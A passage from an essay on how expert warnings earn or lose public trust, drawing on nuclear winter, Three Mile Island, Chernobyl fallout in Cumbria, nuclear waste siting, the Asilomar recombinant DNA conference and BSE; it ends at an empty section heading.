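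The best possible advice in this game was wrong 29 times out of 45, and a forecaster could improve on that record only by leaving more roads icy. The experiment did not test very unreliable warnings, since only 53 to 68 percent were false alarms, and its student participants lost only play money. False alarms in real life can wear people out more. In *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a Nautilus article, the mayor of Carnation, a town in Washington state, says he drove to the evacuation site after each false alarm and found that "nobody's coming up".

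Probabilities can also discourage people from acting on small risks. In a related version of the game, participants who saw a chance of frost between 17 and 23 percent salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, even though salting was worth the money. This is a drawback of stating the probability honestly when warning about an unlikely disaster.

### Nuclear winter

Public warnings about a catastrophe come only a few at a time. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave two about smoke in the atmosphere, seven years apart. He gave the second on television, and it turned out to be wrong.

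The first came from a study that Sagan published in *Science* in December 1983 with Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack. The study, known as TTAPS after their initials, described how a nuclear war would set cities on fire and send soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for months. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* puts the predicted fall in temperature at 15 to 25 °C, enough to destroy harvests in countries that took no part in the war. The five scientists acknowledged that their model could not predict local effects over short periods.

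On 30 October, nearly eight weeks before the *Science* paper appeared, Sagan presented its conclusion to the public in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than ten million Americans. *Science* had already accepted the paper, but many scientists would have read its conclusion in *Parade* before they could read the calculations. Some resented Sagan for using his fame in this way. According to Smithsonian magazine, he also tended to stress the most extreme predictions in public.

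Carl Sagan had contributed little of the research on nuclear winter, but he became its best-known spokesman, so people judged the theory partly by what they thought of him. Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, had a motive to attack him, because the shield would be of little use if even a modest nuclear war froze the planet. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how these supporters attacked Sagan personally and then science in general.

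Nuclear winter also drew scientific objections. TTAPS relied on a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single vertical column. A 2011 letter to *Nature*, reproduced in the partisan blog post *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), argued that this model had overestimated the smoke and that three-dimensional models predicted far less cooling. It also quoted George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public". The physicist Fred Singer dismissed the hypothesis as "politics disguised as science" in an account on the website of the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank.

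*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews four decades of this research. It reports that many studies in the 1980s predicted large effects, as TTAPS had, while others predicted much smaller ones, partly because researchers made different assumptions about the war and the smoke. Here too, officials who took the danger seriously did not necessarily accept Sagan's conclusions about policy. In 1985 the US Department of Defense told Congress that possible effects on the climate only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which in its view meant maintaining deterrence.

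Sagan's second warning was about the Gulf War. On 22 January 1991, as the first Kuwaiti oil wells burned, he went on the television programme *Nightline* and compared the likely effects to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which had caused "the year without a summer". He added that crop failures and starvation seemed "in the cards" for South Asia. Turco had calculated that smoke might rise almost to the stratosphere and cool Asia enough to shut off the monsoon.

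Neither happened. Discover (1992) reported that most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and none seems to have gone above four. Temperatures in Kuwait were at times 20 °F below normal, but the monsoon came. The soot was about half as dark as everyone had expected, so it absorbed less sunlight and rose less. It also mixed with water, which probably helped rain remove it. Firefighters put out the last well in November, although some early estimates had allowed three years. British and German teams, using more complex simulations, had correctly predicted local cooling with no effect on the monsoon.

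Turco blamed the television format, telling Discover that "all the contingencies get dropped out, and you get saddled with one prediction". Sagan had spoken for about two minutes. But the calculation behind the interview was also wrong.

The Kuwait oil fires tested only some parts of the nuclear winter theory. They showed that oil smoke can be paler, stay lower and wash out more easily than TTAPS had assumed. But the wells produced less than 1 percent of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war, and separate oil fires do not create the updraughts of a burning city. The fires also could not show what happens once soot reaches the stratosphere, because hardly any got there. Researchers told Discover that the figures needed revision but the basic theory would survive.

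From 2007, researchers modelled a smaller nuclear war, between India and Pakistan. Most found worldwide effects on the climate, but a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory found negligible ones. Scientists remain divided (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided*). Later work has kept the mechanism, in which soot that reaches the stratosphere cools the ground below, but has not settled how much soot would get there. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies major uncertainties at every stage from the war to its consequences, and recommends that researchers compare their models systematically.

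It is harder to say how much the Kuwait forecast damaged trust in Sagan or other scientists. Discover asked whether people would now ignore scientists who warned about global warming, a different danger studied with similar tools. But Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest in nuclear winter mainly to the end of the Cold War, and also to the mixing of science with politics and the lack of practical policies. They left the general public's reaction for others to study. The episode shows that a famous messenger can bring a theory both attention and criticism, but it doesn't show how many people stopped believing Sagan.

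### Scoring a warning of catastrophe

Weather forecasters can prove their worth because they make many forecasts and soon learn the results. A common method is the Brier score:

score = (probability given – outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gives and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. A single day's score is too little evidence to judge a forecaster, but a year of forecasts will usually separate a good forecaster from a bad one.

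Judging experts by their track record doesn't work for a rare catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 10 percent per decade and another puts it at 1 percent. After a decade without a disaster, the evidence favours the second expert by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 240 years without a disaster to favour that expert by ten to one. The public has no such record for the chances of human extinction that AI researchers give in surveys, and if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to check their estimates.

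A decade without harm doesn't show that a warning was a false alarm, either. In the road game, salting cost a fifth of the possible loss, so it made sense to warn at 20 percent. If a precaution costs a hundredth of the loss, it is worth taking at a 1 percent risk, and no harm will follow 99 out of 100 such warnings even if every one states the risk correctly. But an alarmist with no evidence could offer the same excuse, so listeners need some other way to tell sound warnings from baseless ones.

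A warner can give them one by making dated predictions about the steps that would lead to the disaster. Sagan and Turco's forecast depended on how dark the smoke was, how high it rose and how long it stayed up. Before the fires spread, they could have published a figure for each and a date for checking it. Suppose a warner's theory gives an intermediate event an 80 percent chance by next year, and a rival theory gives it 40 percent. If the event does not happen, the odds on the warner's theory fall to a third of what they were (0.2 ÷ 0.6). Two independent failures of this kind cut the odds to a ninth, nearly as large a drop as the 240 quiet years would cause. If both events happen, the odds rise fourfold.

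Someone warning of a risk can also state in advance what would change their mind. Those who warned about the oil fires, for example, could have promised to withdraw the monsoon forecast if most of the smoke was still below three miles by April. Such a promise makes a failed forecast harder to explain away, so someone who only wanted attention would have a reason to avoid making that promise. It also gives opponents something definite to dispute.

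Neither method tests the last step. An expert could be right about every earlier stage and still be wrong that it ends in catastrophe. For example, a perfect forecast of the height of smoke would not prove that harvests will fail. The two sides also have to disagree about the predictions, because otherwise a correct one would not favor either side. Lay audiences might not give experts credit for any of this, since a list of conditions is less gripping than a prediction of a year without a summer. The vaccine experiments are somewhat encouraging, because people in them were more forgiving of an authority that had told them beforehand it might be wrong.

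## What does the history of nuclear power show about trust?

Over more than seventy years of nuclear power, people living near reactors, farmers whose land was hit by fallout and towns asked to take radioactive waste have had to decide whether to believe officials and engineers. Each accident or campaign happened only once, so this history can't separate causes as an experiment can. But it shows what experts told people, what the experts got wrong and what followed over the next years or decades.

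### The meteor comparison

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics doubted that it could do both honestly. At hearings in 1972 on emergency cooling systems, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories described doubts about safety that the commission had played down. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave reactor regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a separate agency.

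The new regulator inherited an unfinished study of reactor accidents, a three-year, $3 million project funded by the AEC. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the AEC directed it. Their team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, such as a stuck valve and an operator who misreads a gauge. Analysts estimate how likely each failure is and combine the estimates into a probability for the accident. According to the NRC's own history of the project, some AEC officials wanted to use this method to prove that reactors were safe, by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

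The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident would kill 1,000 people or more about once in a million years, as often as a meteor would kill that many. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* simplified this for television, telling viewers that the chance of "a serious nuclear accident" was about equal to that of a meteor hitting a city. But the study also put the chance of a melted core at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one every 200 years for 100 reactors. Most people would call a melted core serious even if nobody died.

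The comparison also counted only deaths soon after an accident, leaving out later cancers, and presented the probabilities with more confidence than the limited data allowed. Its death rates didn't address people's dread of an accident. Critics attacked the study so strongly that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the summary described the full report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary, called the study's peer review inadequate, and warned against relying on the study's absolute risk figures.

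Ten weeks later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By then, American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 450 years. If the rate was one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melted core in that time was about 2 percent. If the rate was one per 1,000, the chance was about 36 percent, so the accident was about 16 times as likely under the more pessimistic figure.

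Yet the accident also restored the study's reputation among engineers. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident, and regulators now use its method routinely. The analysis was therefore more useful than its critics allowed, but people who read only the public summary could not have known how unreliable that summary was. If officials had published the fault trees with wide margins of error and left out the comparison with meteors, they would have had much less to withdraw.

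### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood their instruments then cut back the emergency supply. That morning Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relying on the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, told reporters that everything was under control. By the afternoon he told them that the company had given both him and them conflicting information.

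On Friday the confusion spread to the regulator. A helicopter crew measured a burst of radiation directly above the plant. NRC officials near Washington misunderstood where the reading came from and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first told people to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. At a press conference the same morning, Jack Herbein, a company vice-president, told reporters that he did not see why the company had to tell them everything it did.

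*Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Kemeny Commission, 1979) found that the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, lost its credibility with officials and the press in the first three days, partly because it was slow to confirm bad news. Neither the company nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a plan for informing the public. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, decided not to comment, even when its officials believed that others were spreading misinformation. But the report found no systematic cover-up. Many of the officials who gave out wrong information did not know the facts.

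Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, arrived on Friday afternoon as President Carter's personal representative. The governor and the White House had agreed that only Denton would speak about the condition of the plant, while the governor's office would speak about evacuation. Denton gave regular, informal briefings in everyday language and a North Carolina accent, and was willing to admit what he did not know.

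Denton's hardest test came on Saturday evening, when a news agency reported that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode within days. Some of his colleagues feared the same. Denton appeared with the governor and told reporters that there was no immediate danger. Carter toured the plant with him the next day, and on Monday Denton announced that the bubble had shrunk greatly.

Denton stood out from the earlier speakers because he could inspect the plant, had the technical knowledge to interpret what he saw, and did not work for the company that had to defend it. His manner probably helped, but he was also an expert, like the friendly specialist in the experiments on relatability. The NRC's name cannot explain his success, because the agency had caused much of Friday's alarm from its offices near Washington.

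He also had advantages that another spokesman might lack. Once he was the only source on the reactor's condition, no other official could contradict him in public. His reassurances kept proving correct because the reactor was cooling, and almost anyone would have looked candid compared with Metropolitan Edison. If the bubble had exploded, people might remember his calm as complacency.

The Kemeny Commission criticised the arrangement for giving the company no role in informing the public, and for leaving reporters without a central source on radiation outside the plant, which was what the neighbours most needed to know. It also examined the common complaint that journalists had spread panic, and found that the sources they quoted had, overall, made more reassuring statements than alarming ones.

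Many people left despite the reassurance. The governor's advice to leave covered only a few thousand women and children, but a telephone survey of about 1,500 households, reported in *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980), found that about 144,000 people had left, or 39 percent of those living within 15 miles. On average they travelled 100 miles and stayed away for five days. A family with a car and relatives elsewhere could reasonably decide that a few days away were worth the trouble, so those who left did not necessarily distrust the experts.

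In the longer run, distrust and support for nuclear power coexisted. *Risk cognition and the public* reports surveys of people living within 50 miles of the plant in 1979, 1980 and 1982. Most respondents expected one or two more similar accidents in their lifetimes, and they thought the public was still losing trust in government and the power companies. But they wanted nuclear plants to keep operating, with better safeguards.

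### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Metropolitan Edison did not know what was happening inside its reactor. The British scientists who advised farmers after the 1986 Chernobyl accident had good measurements but were wrong about the soil. In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northwest England and parts of Wales and Scotland. The government at first said there was no risk. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and Wales, and told farmers to expect the ban to last three weeks.

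Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, gives the figures that made three weeks look safe. Lamb from the Cumbrian hills had contained about 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the legal limit was 1,000. A lamb excretes half of its caesium about every 12 days, so after *t* days

caesium = 1,500 × ½^(*t*/12)

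This falls below the limit in about seven days and reaches roughly 450 by the end of the third week. But the formula assumes that the lamb eats no more caesium. Scientists had studied caesium in lowland clay, which binds it and keeps it out of new grass. The acid, peaty soil of the hills leaves it free for plants to take up, so the sheep kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions covered more than four million sheep at the start, and the last of them ended only on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

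For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian farmers at length about these events and found that they judged the scientists more by their behaviour than by their message. After three weeks, nobody had admitted a mistake. Officials then advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys, but there was so little of it that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another official expected contamination levels to fall once the sheep were fed straw, which sheep don't eat.

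An experiment on the hillsides further damaged trust. Scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, in different amounts on fenced plots and compared the sheep on each. The farmers warned them that hill sheep are used to roaming and lose condition when fenced in, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead anyway, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

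Farmers also watched their sheep being tested. One told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep had failed, and that the man with the counter retested them until only three did. Repeating a rough measurement on a jumping animal is sensible, but the farmer had never heard officials say that the readings were rough. A farmers' union representative said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

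The farmers were slower to accept a better-founded claim, that the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The most contaminated area lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale. Scientists said they could tell the sources apart because one form of caesium decays much faster than another. The ratio of the slow form to the fast was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the secrecy around the 1957 fire. They had also asked for measurements of the hilltops from before 1986, but the ministry had none. Scientists later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the fire.

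The case has become the standard argument against the deficit model, because farmers who supposedly lacked information had some that the scientists needed. It doesn't show that lay people in general are good judges of technical claims, as Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) pointed out. They argued that scientists should have consulted the farmers because they were experts on hill sheep, though without certificates. The same argument would not give everyone worried about caesium a say on its chemistry. Wynne's evidence also comes from interviews after the advice had failed, when farmers had good reason to look back on earlier events with suspicion.

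Some scientists did earn the farmers' trust. According to Nisbet, the staff of the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology lived nearby, spoke plainly and were open about uncertainty. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them. They came to trust local officials whom they knew by name, but remained deeply mistrustful of central government. Nisbet took part in the later work with farmers, so this is partly an insider's account, but it agrees with what Wynne heard in the 1980s.

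By 1997 people trusted the measurements enough to make it harder to end the restrictions. Radiation scientists discussed alternatives with farmers and other interested groups but found none that suited everyone. The testing continued, partly because it reassured people who bought lamb. In 2012 the highest estimated dose to a consumer was about a fifth of the recommended limit, but a few Welsh farmers still worried that ending the testing would harm the reputation of their meat.

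### Advertising a waste site in Nevada

In the United States, the nuclear industry tried to win over local people with advertising. In December 1987, Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, Nevada, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as a national storage site for highly radioactive waste. Nevada had no reactors of its own, and for decades the federal government had tested nuclear weapons there while telling residents that the fallout was harmless. In 1989 the state legislature banned storing such waste in Nevada.

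Many experts thought the opposition irrational. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, by Slovic, Flynn and Layman, quotes Harold Lewis, the physicist who led the review of the Reactor Safety Study, as calling waste disposal "a non-risk". Lewis had shown that he could criticise the industry's claims, so his opinion was not simply an insider's. But he was describing a properly constructed site, and many residents doubted that the department would build one properly.

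Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevada residents for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. Residents' willingness to accept the repository depended above all on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it safely. Offers of yearly payments did not significantly reduce the opposition. As with the surveys on genetically modified food, these answers don't show whether people opposed the repository because they distrusted the department or expressed distrust because they already opposed the repository.

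The American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, began its campaign in January 1991. It hired local consultants, including an adviser to the governor and a veteran Republican strategist. SourceWatch's *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* describes a plan written in military language, with television advertisements providing "air cover". The advertisements' message was that the risks were small and that the studies of the mountain should go ahead. Then the plan leaked, and Nevadans could read how the industry intended to manage their opinions.

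Surveys had shown that Nevadans opposed the site by about four to one, and the campaign did not change this. Among people who had seen the advertisements, about half said their opinion had stayed the same, and about twice as many had become less favourable to the site as had become more favourable. In *The Nevada initiative*, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz (1993) wrote that the campaign failed because its managers had misunderstood what the dispute was about, had been caught trying to manipulate opinion covertly, and lacked the trust they needed to talk credibly about risk.

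The figures are good evidence that the campaign failed and weaker evidence that it backfired. People who already opposed the site may have said the advertisements put them off as another way of objecting to it, and there was no comparison group of people who had not seen the advertisements. Flynn and Slovic also worked on research paid for by the state of Nevada, which was fighting the project. Their explanation is still plausible, because the advertisers had an obvious vested interest and were vouching for a department that residents distrusted.

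Congress overrode Nevada's formal objection in 2002. The Obama administration withdrew its support for the project in 2009 and 2010, and the site has never received any waste.

### A veto in Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden also met local resistance, and both gave the host municipality the right to refuse. In Finland, Posiva, the company responsible for the waste, screened the whole country and then studied four sites in detail. All four were suitable, so Posiva could take local acceptance into account when it chose Olkiluoto. The site is in Eurajoki, a municipality that already had nuclear reactors. The local council agreed, and Physics Today's *European Union nations grapple with nuclear waste storage* reports that parliament approved the site in 2001. The government licensed construction in 2015.

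Sweden took longer. A 1977 law required a plan for the spent fuel from new reactors, and engineers soon began looking for suitable rock without asking the people who lived there. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007) calls this period a "technocratic failure". In 1992 the waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality in the country to ask for volunteers. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, allowed preliminary studies but then voted against going further. SKB left and turned to places that already had nuclear plants. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. The local council voted in favour in 2020, and the national government approved the plan in 2022.

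A community with the right to refuse a project has to take less on trust. Residents who can still say no next year risk little by letting engineers drill this year, and a company that knows they can refuse has a reason to answer their questions. The citizens' board that impressed Slovic's students had a similar power. The two northern votes also made the Swedish promise somewhat more credible, because SKB had kept it when it was inconvenient.

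Eurajoki and Östhammar differed from Nevada in more than the veto. They had lived with reactors for years and depended on them for jobs and taxes. Finns have high trust in their state. climatechange.ie's *Finland works quietly to bury its nuclear reactor waste* also points to a 1983 decision that made the companies responsible for their own waste and left the government to approve and regulate, whereas the American government took on the job itself and exposed it to national politics.

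It also matters who holds the veto. Officials in Nye County, the sparsely populated county that contains Yucca Mountain, were willing to host the waste, but the state, where most people live around Las Vegas, was not. A purely local veto on the Nordic model might therefore have led to approval of the site, and probably to a bitter dispute with people living along the transport routes.

Local consent doesn't establish that a site is safe, either, and a council with a veto still has to decide which experts to believe. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government to refuse permission unless the nuclear waste company SKB could settle doubts about whether its copper canisters would corrode, while the radiation safety authority advised approval with conditions. A paper from nonuclear.se (2019), a site run by Swedish environmental groups, sets out both opinions.

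### Support in 2025 and 2026

Americans have become more favourable to nuclear power. In March 2025, Gallup found that 61 percent supported its use for electricity and 35 percent opposed it. Support was up from 55 percent in 2023 and one point below the record set in 2010. In March 2026, Gallup asked a different question and found that 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest figure in five surveys since 2013.

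People are less keen on having a plant nearby. In 2026, 45 percent favoured building one in their area and 53 percent opposed it, compared with 34 and 63 percent in 2001 (Gallup, 2026). The answers differed more between men and women than between parties or age groups.

| Group, March 2026 | Favour a local nuclear plant | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 38% |
| Women | 31% | 67% |
| Republicans | 56% | 43% |
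| Independents | 44% | 54% |
| Democrats | 41% | 57% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 50% | 47% |
| Aged 55 and over | 39% | 59% |

Americans still object less to living near a nuclear plant than near an AI data centre. Seven in ten told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their area.

Pollsters explain the recovery mainly by the demand for energy. Gallup attributes the rise largely to Republicans and independents and to growing openness to nuclear power as a low-emission source, according to a summary quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025). Gallup also notes that technology companies have promised to expand nuclear power to supply their data centres. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that has long polled for the industry, found that people who saw energy as a serious national problem were more favourable, and that 87 percent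 expected nuclear power to be important in meeting the country's needs. Age may also matter, since nobody under 40 remembers Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

None of these explanations involves better communication or renewed trust in the industry. They are also interpretations of surveys taken at one time, and the cause and effect in Bisconti's result could be reversed, since people who like nuclear power may be more willing to say that the country needs more energy.

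### Did communication make much difference?

The recovery suggests another reading of the whole history, in which what happened to nuclear power depended on cost, accidents and existing attitudes, and hardly at all on how experts spoke about it.

Cost is the strongest explanation for the decline in reactor construction. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, a year before Three Mile Island, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high and projects ran far over budget. Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, when most Americans favoured nuclear power, cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. Public distrust may have added to costs through lawsuits and stricter rules, but even a trusted industry would have had trouble finding customers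 at those costs.

Accidents don't fully explain public opinion about nuclear power. Gallup found that 57 percent of Americans favoured it just before the Fukushima accident in 2011, and 57 percent again a year later. By 2016 support had fallen to 44 percent, although there had been no new accident. Petrol was cheap at the time, and Americans worried little about energy supplies. An accident in Japan may have mattered less to Americans than the one in Pennsylvania, where people had to decide whether to leave their homes.

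Existing attitudes explain much of what happened in Nevada, where most people opposed the site before the first advertisement appeared. They explain less in Cumbria. The farmers had largely stayed out of a 1977 public inquiry into Sellafield's expansion, many had relatives who worked there, and blaming it was against their interests because a local source of contamination could have permanently damaged their sales. Most had a reason to believe the scientists but still came to doubt them. Wynne thought that private doubts had been building since the 1957 fire. If so, the failed advice triggered the farmers' distrust but was not its only cause. But those older doubts were about official secrecy, so they too began with how the authorities had dealt with the public.

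Communication therefore seems to have mattered most when people had to choose whom to believe, and least in shaping national opinion on nuclear power. Pennsylvanians believed Denton over Metropolitan Edison, and Cumbrian farmers believed local ecologists over the ministry. In both places, the trusted experts had inspected the reactor or the hillside themselves and had not given earlier reassurances that they needed to defend.

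## What does the history of genetic engineering show about trust?

Nuclear officials often lost trust because they had earlier reassurances to defend. The public argument over genetic engineering, by contrast, began with a warning from the scientists doing the experiments. Two decades later, many Europeans did not believe the companies and governments telling them that GM food was safe.

### Scientists who paused their own work

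In the early 1970s, biochemists in California learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They called the result recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an engineered strain that escaped might spread among people. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments designed to give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or to link DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that useful research would suffer.

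Putting off one's own research is a sacrifice that makes a warning more credible, and several of the signatories led the field. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause. Self-interest also played a part. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) mentions a *Science* article from the time that warned that research might be curtailed if the public came to doubt that scientists were responsible.

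In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly American men, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to decide whether to end the pause. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alex Capron, one of the few lawyers there, recalls that most participants were excited about the work they would soon be doing. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to resume with or without guidelines. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. Capron, who thought that society should decide, also told them, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments."

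The organisers of the Asilomar conference wrote a proposal overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most research go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
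| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses inside bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, or genes for toxins | Wait for better facilities and safer hosts |

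Berg and his co-organisers wanted strict standards at first, which scientists would revise as they learned more. They also wrote that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious than they suspected. The hazards did turn out to be less serious, and by 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had turned the Asilomar statement into official guidelines, relaxed them that year and again in 1980. Because the scientists had said beforehand that they might be overestimating the danger, they could soften their position without contradicting themselves. The lack of harm does not prove that the warning was mistaken, since researchers were taking precautions.

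The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory accidents. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against GM crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who complained that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" and excluded the genetic alteration of humans and deliberate misuse. The historian Susan Wright is more critical. In *Spineless Again*, a blog post by the campaign group Biosafety Now, she argues that the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls the NIH had already decided on, so the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda.

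Few participants knew two facts that would have made the meeting look worse. The biologist Matthew Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had also discovered to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were secretly patenting a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the patenting had become public, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick. Still, the meeting probably reached agreement only because it kept to narrow questions, such as which experiments needed an air lock. Participants could hardly have settled in four days whether anyone should alter human genes.

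### The Cambridge hearings

Asilomar did not reassure the public. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, though none became law. The best-known local dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor and a longtime opponent of the university, called a public hearing on 23 June 1976 that ran until one in the morning. *Current Opinion*, a piece by Science for the People in an activist magazine, reports that after a second hearing on 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous work. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

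The council also set up a citizens' board. Some people wanted it to include supporters, opponents and neutral members, but the city manager thought this would create antagonism, so the city chose residents who had taken no side (City of Cambridge, 1976). They included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development (Cambridge Day). None had done biological research, although the physician specialized in infectious diseases. The city asked them whether the experiments might harm public health in Cambridge, a much narrower question than whether scientists should do genetic engineering at all.

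The board met twice a week for four months, visited laboratories and staged a debate between two Nobel laureates. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony and 25 of deliberation. In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February the council passed almost all of their recommendations into law, and even Vellucci voted in favour.

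Residents now had the opinion of neighbours who had no experiments to protect and could have said no, which is a better reason to accept a laboratory than Harvard's own assurance. But nobody surveyed residents before and after, so it's unclear how many the board convinced. The board also had a fairly easy case because, according to Cambridge Day, the scientists who wanted to proceed had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. If a company had made an equally polished argument with weaker data, a board might have wrongly given the same answer.

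Scientists who had issued the warning were unhappy with the result. In 1977 Berg told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and Watson called the affair a tactical mistake. But Distillations quotes David Baltimore, another signatory, as saying that things would have been much worse if they had kept quiet. His claim can't be tested, because we can't observe how Cambridge would have reacted if they had.

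### Beef, soya and tomato purée

Britain's dispute over GM food followed a much more damaging one over beef. In 1986 vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle. An expert working party concluded in 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong. Ministers repeated the conclusion much more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

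On 20 March 1996 the government told Parliament that ten people had a new form of a fatal human brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The disease has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain. The public felt betrayed, even though an official inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that ministers and officials had not lied. The inquiry found that they had believed the risk was remote and were afraid of causing a panic.

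American ships brought the first GM soya to Europe later that year. Suppliers had mixed it with ordinary soya, which goes into a large share of processed foods, so shoppers could not avoid it. They had reacted differently to a GM tomato purée that two British supermarkets began selling in February 1996. The tins were clearly labelled as containing genetically modified tomatoes, cost less than the ordinary kind, and sold well until the controversy grew. The labels may have helped, but so may the lower price and the timing, since the purée went on sale a month before the announcement about BSE.

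### The Pusztai affair

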